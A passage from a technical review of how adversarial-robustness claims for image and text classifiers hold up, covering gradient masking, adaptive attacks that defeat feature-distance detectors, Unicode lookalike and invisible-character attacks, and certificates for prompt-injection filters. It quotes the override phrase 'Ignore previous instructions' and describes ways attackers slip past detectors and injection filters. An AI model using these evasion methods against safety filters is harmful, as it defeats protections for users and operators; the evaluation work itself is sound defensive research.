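The classifier trained against FGSM was more accurate under FGSM than without any attack, and doubling ε raised its accuracy further, to 88.5%. Training had made the loss rise sharply near the image and then fall, so the first gradient was misleading. PGD found an adversarial input for every image, but a researcher who used only FGSM would conclude that such inputs are rare for this classifier.

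Feature Scatter's weakness was harder to detect. Its accuracy was almost the same under PGD and SPSA, and PGD reduced it to 0% when there was no limit on the size of the changes. Only AutoAttack showed that the 67.5% accuracy under PGD greatly overstated the model's robustness. This weakens an argument in *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, that robustness to small changes is more likely to be real if larger changes defeat the model. The study also tests for masking more directly by replacing a defence's gradient with random noise. For one defence, the attack worked about as well with noise, so the real gradient contained little useful information.

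Gomes wanted to measure the degree of gradient masking, and one of the two best measures was the similarity between FGSM and PGD. It was below 0.5 for every classifier that Gomes judged to be masking its gradients and above 0.58 for every other defended classifier. But undefended classifiers scored between 0.06 and 0.29, as low as the worst cases of masking, so a low score could mean either masking or a lack of robustness. Gomes judged the measure partly by how well it tracked the gap in accuracy between FGSM and stronger attacks. Some agreement was likely because the measure itself compares FGSM with PGD, a stronger attack. Gomes also notes that scores are not comparable between network architectures.

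High alignment between the gradients at successive attack steps doesn't show that a model is robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on small classifiers of clothing images. Two adversarially trained models had about the same alignment but substantially different accuracy under attack. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished the models better.

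A gradient can be accurate close to an input and still lead an attack away from adversarial inputs. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes an image defence, checks that its gradients are neither tiny nor huge and that they match the measured change in loss over short distances. The gradients passed, which makes vanishing gradients and calculation errors unlikely. But the check covers only the immediate surroundings of each image, so it does not rule out misleading gradients. In Gomes's results, the classifier trained against FGSM had an average gradient length of 0.74, compared with 0.02 for the one trained against PGD.

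Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that many attacks return the last input they tried, even if it is not adversarial and an earlier one was. It provides automatic checks for this and for masked gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, no single procedure yet detects masking across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agent-based systems.

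For text classifiers, Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling the logits and repeating the attack. If the attack now succeeds more often, the earlier result overstated the classifier's robustness.

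## How did image defences based on feature distances fare against adaptive attacks?

Several image defences from 2017 to 2020 relied on distances between embeddings, which researchers in this area usually call features. Some rejected images with unusual features, and others trained the network to keep the classes far apart. Most of the reported robustness disappeared under stronger attacks, except where the network was also trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training.

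### Giving one image the features of another

Most attacks on image classifiers aim for a different label. Sabour and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, aimed for a different embedding. The attacker takes a source image, such as a dog, and a guide image from another class, such as a bird. As *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) formulates the problem, the attacker looks for an image x′ that makes

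‖φ(x′) − φ(guide)‖²

as small as possible while every pixel stays within δ of the source. Here φ is the embedding at a layer the attacker chooses. The result, called a feature adversary, still looks like the dog, but its embedding is close to the bird's. Sabour and colleagues also converted the altered embeddings back into pictures, which resembled the guide image, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The target doesn't have to come from a real image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a method that moves an image's features towards any values the attacker picks.

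*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found a similar pattern by comparing adversarial images with real photographs. Many of the adversarial images had features far from those of their original class, and the great majority had features close to those of the attacker's target class.

Suppose that natural images of dogs and birds are at least 25 apart in feature space, and that an attacker alters a dog image so that its embedding is within 1 of a bird's. The minimum class distance Δ for the natural images is still 25. More photographs would probably never reveal the problem, because nobody would take one with exactly those pixel changes. Any score that varies continuously with the embedding, such as a logit, a density estimate or the distance to the nearest training image, will be nearly the same for the altered dog as for the real bird, so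 a detector that accepts the bird by a clear margin will usually accept the dog too.

The attack also gives a lower bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant L. The dog's embedding moved by at least 24, so if the image moved by 2, L is at least 12.

A small enough L rules out feature adversaries within a given budget, but distances between natural images can't.

### Detectors that look for unusual features

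A density detector estimates how many natural images of the predicted class have embeddings near the input's, and rejects the input if there are too few. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors looked for various differences between adversarial and natural images, and Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten by choosing a suitable loss for each. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

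Roth and colleagues (2019) built a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the differences between the classifier's logits change too much. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed each pixel by up to 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks leave two kinds of traces. An attack that minimizes the change to an image stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. PGD keeps increasing the loss, so its images have unusually large logit margins. They avoided both traces by making an image's logits match those of a natural image from another class. Every attack fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detector caught none, though it rejected some natural images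 by mistake.

An attacker who can match a natural image's logits can also choose the logit margin, so treating small or large margins as suspicious doesn't stop such an attacker.

### Pushing the classes apart in hidden layers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, attributed adversarial examples mainly to classes lying too close together in feature space. Their network learns a centre for each class during training. An extra loss term pulls each image's features towards the centre of its own class, pushes them away from the other centres, and pushes the centres apart.

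Mustafa and colleagues also state a guarantee. Let λ be the furthest that an attacker with budget ε can move an image's features. If the closest two images from different classes are more than 2λ apart in feature space, the attacker can't move both to the same features. From this, they conclude that the classifier's boundary is robust.

The distance in this condition is Δ. The condition would be enough for a nearest-neighbour rule, but not for the conventional trained head that Mustafa and colleagues' classifier used. Their loss also rewards a larger Δ without limiting λ, which could grow just as quickly.

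The experiments nevertheless looked convincing. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, a network with ordinary training had 0.01% accuracy under PGD. Accuracy rose to 13.6% with the separation loss at the last layer, 20.7% with it at two layers, and 27.2% with it at three. Adding adversarial training raised it to 46.7%.

The model also passed three of the usual checks for gradient masking. When Mustafa and colleagues included the separation loss in the attack, the accuracy of the model trained without adversarial training barely changed, at 27.1%.

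Their PGD attack, however, took only ten steps of ε/10 from a random starting point. A pixel that starts near one end of its allowed range can't reach the other end in ten such steps, so the attack could have stopped too early.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack so that results would depend less on settings like these. It combines four attacks:

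- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on the logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged, so overconfidence alone can't hide the gradient.
- FAB, the attack that Ngnawé and colleagues used to estimate input margins.
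- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already recommended taking the best attack for each image, because attacks with similar overall success rates may succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 non-randomised models from published defences. Forty-eight of them had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

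The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for the models most relevant to feature distances and for a model that had only adversarial training. "Ratio loss" is the second attack in the list.

| Model | Claimed | Cross-entropy | Ratio loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated hidden layers | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 33.9% | 0.3% |
| Fixed class centres | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
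| Fixed class centres with adversarial training | 55.0% | 57.1% | 43.5% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| Metric learning with adversarial training | 50.0% | 49.7% | 47.4% | 57.0% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial training alone | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

The first row shows Mustafa and colleagues' defence. The claimed 32.3% lies between their figures of 27.2% and 46.7%, so it probably comes from another version of the model, and the 0.3% may not apply to the version with adversarial training.

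Auto-PGD used the same type of loss as Mustafa and colleagues, but with 100 steps and an adjustable step size, and reduced accuracy to 8.2%. Poor optimisation therefore probably explains most of the claimed robustness. It could also explain why accuracy rose as they separated classes at more layers, since each added layer may have made adversarial images harder for a ten-step attack to find without making them rarer.

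Even under AutoAttack, this model shows no obvious sign of masking, because the white-box attacks all beat the black-box one.

### Fixing the centres in advance

The second row of the table covers a defence that Pang, Xu and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They argue that the usual training loss spreads features thinly through the space, and that dense clusters would give the network enough examples in each region to learn robustly. They therefore choose a centre for each class before training, spacing the centres as widely as possible. Training minimises the squared distance between an image's features and its class centre, and the classifier picks the class with the closest centre.

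This comes close to maximising an embedding-space margin directly. The head is a nearest-prototype rule, and its radius in feature space is half the difference between an input's distances to the two closest centres.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the classifier's highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The logits are negative distances to the centres. If these distances are squared, as their size suggests, the other centres were about 14 away, so the radius in feature space was about 7. An attacker who changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by up to 0.031 moves the image by at most 1.7 in straight-line distance. Attacks within this limit changed the label of almost every image, so the encoder must typically have stretched distances at least fourfold.

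The large gaps between logits also explain why the cross-entropy attack in the table barely worked, since a lead of 200 is enough for rounding to reduce the gradient to zero. Tramèr and colleagues first divided the logits by a large constant, which lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. They then stopped using cross-entropy and minimised

‖φ(x′) − μ‖²

for the centre μ of each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

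Pang and colleagues said their tests included strong adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the paper had no analysis of adaptive attacks and that its attacks maximised the cross-entropy loss. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence can still be weak if its loss doesn't target the quantity that determines the label.

A defence by Verma and Swami (2019) instead used distances to codewords, which are strings of zeros and ones assigned to each class. It trains several networks to predict the digits and picks the class whose codeword is closest to their combined output. Verma and Swami claimed 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which can't be real robustness because an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same shade of grey. Tramèr and colleagues traced the inflated results to numerically unstable calculations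 after the networks' outputs. They removed these calculations, changed the loss and restarted the attack several times, which reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 to under 5%.

### Attacking a distance threshold on paper

Tramèr and colleagues use a common method for their attacks. They identify the part of the defence that its robustness depends on, then choose the simplest loss that targets it. The loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Finally, they check whether the attack is optimising that loss, and change the optimiser if it isn't.

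Suppose a defence labels an image with a linear head and rejects it if its embedding is more than τ = 3 from the centre of the predicted class. The centres of the dog and bird classes are 25 apart, and an attacker wants a dog to pass as a bird.

The ordinary cross-entropy loss is not consistent for this defence. With a linear head, the bird score can keep rising as the embedding moves past the bird cluster, so the embedding may end up at a distance of 20 beyond the centre. The head then labels the image a bird with high confidence, but the detector rejects it. A researcher who tried only this attack might conclude that the threshold works.

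Adding a second loss term for the detector could help, but the attacker would then have to balance the two. A simpler choice is to pick a natural bird that the defence accepts and minimise the distance to its embedding. Say this bird is 1 from its centre and its boundary distance is 12. Any embedding within 2 of the bird's is within 3 of the centre, so the detector accepts it, and it is also on the bird side of the boundary. In general, the attack succeeds once

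‖φ(x′) − φ(bird)‖ < the smaller of τ − s and r,

where s is the bird's distance from its centre and r is its boundary distance. The same approach works against a density estimate or a nearest-neighbour distance, although the tolerance has to be calculated differently.

Tramèr and colleagues arrived at this loss while attacking a classifier by Li and colleagues (2019), which combined several networks with a detector for unusual class probabilities. Minimising the detector's statistic was slow and didn't work. Matching the logits from one of the internal networks succeeded against 99% of CIFAR-10 images. The classifier took the features of an ordinary image network as its input, and matching those features succeeded every time.

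The attacker still has to check that the loss falls. If the loss jumps around, the gradients may be misleading. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in a defence by Xiao and colleagues (2020), which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so the scores jump when the image changes slightly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random changes at each step and reduced accuracy from a claimed 13% to 0%.

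A second check is to remove the limit on pixel changes. The attacker could then copy the bird image exactly, which would bring the distance to zero. An attack that still stalls far above zero has an optimisation problem. If the distance reaches zero without the limit but stops at 10 with it, the encoder may be restricting the attack. Running the attack with more steps, new starting points and other bird images would test that further.

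Repeatedly failing to match the bird's embedding wouldn't show that the defence is robust, because the attacker only needs an embedding within 3 of the bird centre and on the bird side of the boundary. That embedding can differ from every natural bird's. If matching fails, the attacker should instead minimise the distance to the centre and stop as soon as the defence accepts the image as a bird.

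### When some robustness remains

Feature matching works less well on adversarially trained networks. Engstrom and colleagues (2019) found that it is hard to match an image's logits to those of another class on such a network. Citing this result, Tramèr and colleagues expect that their logit-matching attack would probably fail against Roth and colleagues' noise detector if the underlying classifier were robust. They leave finding a better attack as an open problem.

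In the AutoAttack table, Pang and colleagues' fixed centres kept 43.5% accuracy with adversarial training and 0% without it. The 43.5% is below the claimed 55% and about the same as the 44.0% for adversarial training alone. The model with fixed centres was a smaller network, so the centres may have helped, but this comparison gives little reason to think so.

The table's strongest evidence for feature separation is a model by Mao and colleagues (2019) that combined adversarial training with metric learning, which trains the distances between embeddings directly. It kept 47.4% accuracy under attack, 3.4 percentage points more than adversarial training alone on the same architecture. But other versions of adversarial training on this architecture ranged from 34.2% to 49.1% in Croce and Hein's tests, so differences in training could explain the gain.

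Adding a defence can also remove the benefit of adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues claimed 50% accuracy for an adversarially trained version of their network, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%. If a defence blocks the attack used during training, the network is never trained on the strong adversarial images that adversarial training depends on.

The figures that have held up so far are still upper bounds on robustness, because a stronger attack could lower them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that full automation is impossible because each defence needs its own adaptive attack.

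Controlling L is the other approach with some supporting evidence. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* proves a guarantee for a known L, which a better attack can't overturn. The evidence that Khan and colleagues' Lipschitz-trained encoder is robust comes from attacks they ran themselves, and we know of no independent re-evaluation.

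Khan and colleagues also cite a certificate by Voráček and Hein (2022) that uses distances to prototypes. Their classifier had 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.5% certified robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained network had 9.8% accuracy under attack in the same setting. The certificate covers all images within a certain LPIPS distance of the input. LPIPS measures visual similarity using a neural network's features, so an attacker may be able to leave the certified region with very small pixel changes.

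## How does discrete text change what a distance means?

An attacker can change an image's pixels by tiny amounts and move its features gradually towards a target. This isn't possible with text, because the smallest edit replaces, inserts or deletes a whole character or token, which makes the embedding jump to a new point. As a result, some guarantees are easier to get for text than for images, while others can be valid but cover almost nothing.

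### Counting a text's neighbours

If a text has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 30,000, an attacker can replace each token with 29,999 others, so about 600,000 texts (20 × 29,999) are one substitution away. For two substitutions, there are 190 pairs of positions and 29,999² ways to fill each pair, or about 1.7 × 10¹¹ texts.

The table assumes a classifier that can label 10,000 short texts per second.

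| Perturbation set for a 20-token text | Number of texts | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| One substitution | 600,000 | 1 minute |
| Two substitutions | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 200 days |
| Three substitutions | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 98,000 years |
| Any number of synonym swaps, with five synonyms per token | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 12,000 years |

If the classifier gives all 600,000 texts made by a single substitution the same label as the original, its prediction is certified robust to any one of those substitutions. This check needs no Lipschitz constant or boundary distance, and gradient masking can't affect it because it uses no gradients. If any of the substitutions changes the label, the check will find it.

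The certificate covers only one text, though, and a minute per prompt is slow for a filter. For a longer text, such as a web page of 1,000 tokens, there are 30 million neighbours at one substitution. Checking them takes 50 minutes, and checking two substitutions would take about 1,400 years. Allowing the attacker to insert a token as well as substitute one roughly doubles the number of single edits.

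Digital images also have a finite number of neighbours, but far too many to check. If an attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images.

### Why the minimum class distance is almost always positive

Finiteness also makes a positive minimum class distance Δ unsurprising. In a finite sample, Δ is the smallest of finitely many distances, so it is positive unless a benign text and an attack have exactly the same embedding.

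Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts have different embeddings, with probability one, in decoder-only language models, the type behind most chatbots. The map from prompts to embeddings is therefore injective. In these models, each token's internal vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The paper takes the final vector at the last token as the embedding of the prompt.

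Nikolaou and colleagues fix two different prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' embeddings as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different embeddings, then show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

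The proof doesn't use labels or require training, so even a network with random weights, which can't detect attacks, will have a positive Δ on any sample. Since only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context, Δ would still be positive if the sample contained all of them.

To test the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web text and code, and compared all 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if its embeddings were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found no collisions. The smallest distance between two final-layer embeddings was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 for Phi-4-mini.

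Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten prompts with the closest embeddings, added every token in the vocabulary to the end of each, and again found no collisions. They report comparing over 343 billion pairs per model. That figure matches Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens if they compared only texts that begin with the same prompt, but GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would give only 13 billion pairs. The test covers only ten prompts, each extended by one token. They acknowledge that searching all prompts is infeasible, and none of their experiments involves a classifier or an attack on one.

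Even the size of these distances is a poor guide to robustness. Rounding Llama's weights to 8 bits raised the smallest distance from 1.27 to 6.60, but it is hard to believe that rounding made the model five times as robust. (The 1.27 is for the same unrounded model as the 0.62 above, so the two figures probably come from different samples.)

Injectivity also allows distances to be extremely small. If N embeddings of length 1 are all at least δ apart and each consists of 384 numbers, as in Reflex-Guard, then

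N ≤ (1 + 2/δ)³⁸⁴.

With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 10²²⁹² texts of 512 tokens. If an encoder gives each one its own embedding of this kind, at least two embeddings must be within about 0.000002 of each other. Most of these texts are gibberish, and the closest pair may well have the same label, but a theorem that the embeddings are distinct doesn't rule out a benign text and an attack this close together.

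The theorem also doesn't cover the encoders in most of the detectors discussed so far, which belong to the BERT family or average their output vectors. Averaging or adding vectors can cause collisions. For example, the toy encoder ignores word order, so it gives "previous instructions ignore" the same embedding as "Ignore previous instructions".

Truncation can also cause collisions before the encoder runs. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and many systems cut off the rest. If a benign text fills this limit, adding an attack to the end doesn't change its embedding, so Δ is zero, but a researcher who samples only short texts won't find these cases.

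A minimum distance can support a guarantee if it is taken over every alternative. Nikolaou and colleagues present SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from a model's internal vectors at each position. It works from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. They prove that it still finds the right tokens if noise moves each vector by less than half the smallest distance between the candidates' vectors for that position.

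This is the same reasoning that gives a nearest-neighbour rule a radius of Δ/2. It works here because the minimum is taken over the whole vocabulary rather than a sample, and because the noise acts on the vectors. An attacker who edits text isn't restricted to small movements of the vectors.

### The embedding gap

Injectivity concerns the embeddings of actual texts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not injective over arbitrary inputs, and that language models count as invertible only if we restrict the inputs. This matters for verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network assigns one label to a whole region of space, because nearly all points in such a region correspond to no text.

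A ball around a sentence's embedding contains infinitely many points, but it may contain no other sentence's embedding. A proof about the ball is then correct but covers only the sentence at its centre, and the paraphrases it was meant to cover may all lie outside. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap.

Casadio and colleagues try to narrow the gap by fitting the regions to real sentences. Their method has five steps:

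1. Generate variants of each sentence. Some contain typos, some have words repeated, deleted or reordered, and some are rephrasings by a language model.
2. Embed the sentence and its variants with a sentence encoder. In the main experiments, the classifier receives 30 numbers per sentence.
3. Draw a box around these embeddings, after rotating the data so that the box fits more tightly. They call the box a semantic subspace.
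4. Train the classifier on the worst points that PGD finds inside the boxes.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives each box a single label.

The classifier in these proofs is a small two-layer network that takes the encoder's embeddings as input. The proofs don't cover the encoder itself, so they don't limit how far an edit to a sentence can move its embedding.

Casadio and colleagues tested the method on two datasets where mistakes could have legal or medical consequences. One has 6,800 queries, half of which may require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human. The other has 2,917 queries, about half of them medical. The classifier's test accuracy was about 94% on both.

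They report verifiability, the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof, and generalisability, the share of newly generated variants whose embeddings fall inside the regions. The table compares the boxes with cubes that extend a fixed distance from each sentence in every direction. The adversarial training column shows the best network for each type of region.

| Dataset | Regions | Verified, ordinary training | Verified, adversarial training | New variants inside |
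|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.7% | 98.2% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cubes, ±0.05 | 1.8% | 18.5% | 38.5% |
| Robot questions | Boxes around word-level changes | 11.7% | 45.1% | 47.7% |
| Medical queries | Cubes, ±0.005 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Cubes, ±0.05 | 38.0% | 62.6% | 28.5% |
| Medical queries | Boxes around rephrasings | 61.6% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

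The smallest cubes show that verifiability alone can be misleading. For the medical queries, the verifier proved nearly all of the 989 cubes robust, but together they contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants. One large box around all the robot questions, trimmed to exclude other sentences, contained 50.9% of variants, but the verifier could not prove it robust.

Fitting the regions to sentences helps. The boxes for the robot questions have about the same volume as the larger cubes, yet they contain more variants and are much easier to verify. They contain nearly half the variants while filling less than one part in 10²² of the smallest box around the whole training set, so volume is a very poor measure of how many sentences a region covers.

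The last two columns can't simply be combined, because generalisability counts variants in all the boxes, including those the verifier failed to verify. If variants were spread evenly across the boxes, about 22% of the robot question variants and 24% of the medical query variants would fall in a verified one. The true figures could be lower, since the boxes that contain the most variants may also be the hardest to verify.

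A box that a verifier fails to prove robust may still be robust. The table uses the verifier ERAN for the smallest cubes and a more precise one, Marabou, for the rest. On the medical boxes with adversarial training, ERAN verified 57.4%, Marabou 82.2% and a third verifier, αβ-CROWN, 88.4%. The network and the boxes were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the verifiers' proof methods.

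I would treat the generalisability figures with more caution. The new variants come from some of the same generators that shaped the boxes, and most are typos and small word changes, so they are weak evidence about freely written paraphrases. Covering half of all random variants may be useful for a chatbot whose users phrase an honest question unpredictably, but it helps a prompt-injection filter much less, because an attacker can look for a variant in the other half.

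### Characters that look the same

Some edits are invisible to a reader but can change the embedding substantially. The Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart look identical on screen, but computers store them as different characters. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, attacked text models with four kinds of change that leave the displayed text the same or almost the same:

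- lookalike letters from other alphabets;
- invisible characters, such as spaces of zero width;
- control characters that make the text appear in a different order from the one in which it is stored;
- extra letters followed by a backspace, which removes them from the screen but not from the stored text.

These changes affect the classifier through its tokeniser. If "previous" contains one Cyrillic letter, the tokeniser may split the word into several rare fragments or replace it with a single token that stands for anything unknown. In either case, the encoder does not receive the embedding it learned for "previous".

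Boucher and colleagues added five pairs of an extra letter and a backspace to "You are a coward and a fool", which cut a classifier's toxicity score from 96.8% to 8.2%. They didn't measure how far the embedding moved. If the classifier has a logistic head, the score before conversion to a probability fell by 5.8, so the embedding moved by at least 5.8 divided by the length of the weight vector.

Boucher and colleagues also attacked IBM's toxic-content classifier with up to five changes to each of 250 toxic sentences. Lookalike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect. They think the tokeniser probably discards invisible characters, in which case the embedding doesn't move. The same edit can therefore move the embedding far in one system and not at all in another, even if the networks after the tokeniser are equally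 stable.

Tokenisation also affects the unit in which a certificate counts edits. If a lookalike letter makes the tokeniser split one token into three, the attacker has changed one character but made one token substitution and two token insertions. A certificate for any two token substitutions doesn't cover this change.

Input normalisation can remove many of these cases. Before the text reaches the tokeniser, a normaliser deletes invisible characters, replaces lookalikes with the letters they resemble and resolves control characters. If it maps every text in a set to the same text, the classifier must give them all the same label. This certifies robustness across the whole set, whatever the encoder or margin.

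It is hard to make the normaliser complete without damaging ordinary text. Boucher and colleagues tried the most general approach, rendering the text as an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. On a translation model, this stopped all attacks using invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most using lookalikes. But the software sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the model's translation score by 6.2%.

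*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested normalisation on detectors of AI-written text. Normalisation exactly restored 97% of documents attacked with zero-width characters. When the attack substituted lookalike characters, a table of 47 hand-picked pairs reversed 61.8% of the substitutions, while the Unicode standard's full list reversed 98.0%. Yet the full list didn't restore detection, and it caused four of the nine detectors to misclassify more human-written text as AI-written. The shorter table caused no such increase.

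Normalisation also covers only the changes its designers thought of. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested three defences that process text before it reaches the model, including two that remove invisible characters, replace lookalikes and delete sentences resembling known injections. None reduced the success of two attack families the paper calls floods. A normaliser wouldn't catch the toy example's attack either, since "disregard" is an ordinary English word.

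### How many edits does a boundary distance cover?

The r/L rule also works when changes to the text are counted in edits. Suppose that an embedding is 12 from the boundary and that each edit can move it by at most 5. Since 12/5 is 2.4, the rule certifies two edits, which can move the embedding by at most 10. Three edits could move it by as much as 15, so the rule doesn't certify them, even though there may be no three edits that change the label.

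The limit of 5 has to hold for edits to altered texts as well as the original. If the first edit can move the embedding by 5 but a second can move it by another 8, the total could reach 13, and the certificate covers only one edit.

This makes L hard to find by experiment. For a 20-token text, measuring every first substitution takes 600,000 evaluations. Measuring every second one requires the embeddings of all 1.7 × 10¹¹ texts two substitutions away. Anyone who could compute those could check the texts' labels directly and wouldn't need L. The rule saves work only if L is derived from the encoder's structure, which is how most methods for certifying edits work.

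The limit is also a maximum, so a single outlying substitution can make it too large to be useful. Suppose that all but one of the 600,000 substitutions move the embedding by less than 1, and the last one moves it by 13. The rule then certifies no edits. If the outlier is a lookalike character, normalising the text first may remove it and restore the certificate. If it is an ordinary word, an exhaustive check might still show that it moves the embedding away from the boundary and leaves the label unchanged.

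For the same reason, the average distance that a typo or synonym moves an embedding can't replace L, however small that average is.

### Few edits, the same meaning or a small distance?

Two texts can be close because they differ by few edits, mean the same thing, or have nearby embeddings. Claims about robustness often switch between these senses of closeness, but two texts can be close in one sense and far apart in another.

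| Two texts | Close in | Far apart in |
|---|---|---|
| "Pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" | Edits (one word) | Meaning |
| "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" | Meaning | Edits (five words) |
| "paypal" in Latin letters and "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter | Edits and meaning | Embedding, judging by the model's output |
| A benign text that fills BERT's limit, and the same text followed by a long attack | Embedding (identical if the system cuts off the rest) | Edits and meaning |

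The first two pairs come from Casadio and colleagues. The third comes from Boucher and colleagues, who found that Google Translate translated the altered "paypal" into Russian as "папа" ("father").

Operators mostly care whether a filter still blocks an attack after someone rewords it without changing its meaning. But a certificate requires a precisely defined set of perturbations, and nobody has a precise definition for "all texts with the same meaning". Casadio and colleagues note that similarity of meaning can be subjective and depend on context. Researchers therefore prove results about edits or regions of embedding space and use them as substitutes for results about meaning.

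If distance is counted in edits, anyone can check whether a text is within the certified radius, but a larger radius isn't always better. "Do not ignore previous instructions" is two word insertions away from the standard injection phrase, "Ignore previous instructions." A filter certified to block that phrase under any two word insertions would have to block both sentences, even where the longer one is a legitimate warning.

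Embedding distance is supposed to follow meaning more closely, but it depends on which texts the encoder places close together. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's adjusted margin also depends on an encoder in this way, because it uses a second model's embeddings to determine which paraphrases count.

Casadio and colleagues show how this could go wrong with the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" They asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase it, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the encoder placed it inside a verified region around the original, the proof would guarantee that the classifier gives it the same label as the original, which would be wrong.

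## Do text classifiers with well-separated embeddings withstand adaptive attacks?

Thapliyal, whose certificates for a toxic-comment classifier appeared in the first section, also attacked a harmful-prompt detector whose scores separate the two classes widely. This lets us compare a proof with attacks on actual text, although each concerns a different classifier.

### How small shifts build up in a recurrent classifier

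The toxic-comment classifier reads a comment one word at a time and keeps a state of eight numbers. After each word, it updates the state:

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t,

where u_t is the word's token embedding and A and B are learned matrices. The final score is a weighted sum of the last state and the last embedding, and a positive score means "toxic".

The attacker can shift each coordinate of every embedding by up to δ, so each number in the state can end up anywhere within some half-width of its original value. At each word, the update multiplies the old half-widths by the absolute values of A's entries and adds new uncertainty from the current word:

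w_t = |A| w_{t−1} + δ |B| 1,

where 1 is a vector of ones. Suppose the state and the embedding are single numbers, with A = 0.5 and B = 1. The half-width is δ after one word, 1.5δ after two and 1.75δ after three, and it never exceeds 2δ. With A = 1.1, it reaches 16δ after ten words and keeps growing.

For a larger state, Thapliyal measures A by its largest row sum, ‖A‖∞, which is the largest total of absolute values in any row. The contraction condition is ‖A‖∞ < 1. It guarantees that no half-width exceeds

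δ‖B‖∞ / (1 − ‖A‖∞),

however long the text is. The training penalty is proportional to the amount by which ‖A‖∞ exceeds 1. Without the penalty ‖A‖∞ was 1.091, and with it 0.999.

At the classifier's maximum length of 64 words, the bound on the half-width is about 62 times δ‖B‖∞ for the constrained model and 2,900 times for the unconstrained one. It would be 64 times at a row sum of 1 and 89 times at 1.01. The formula therefore doesn't predict the "sharp empirical phase transition" that Thapliyal reports at a row sum of 1, at least for texts this short.

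Thapliyal also claims that the interval always grows without limit once the row sum reaches 1, but that isn't true of every matrix. If A has the rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0, 0.5), its largest row sum is 1.1, yet the half-widths level off at 4.4δ and 2δ when each word adds δ to both. Whether they level off depends on the largest eigenvalue of |A|, which is 0.5 here.

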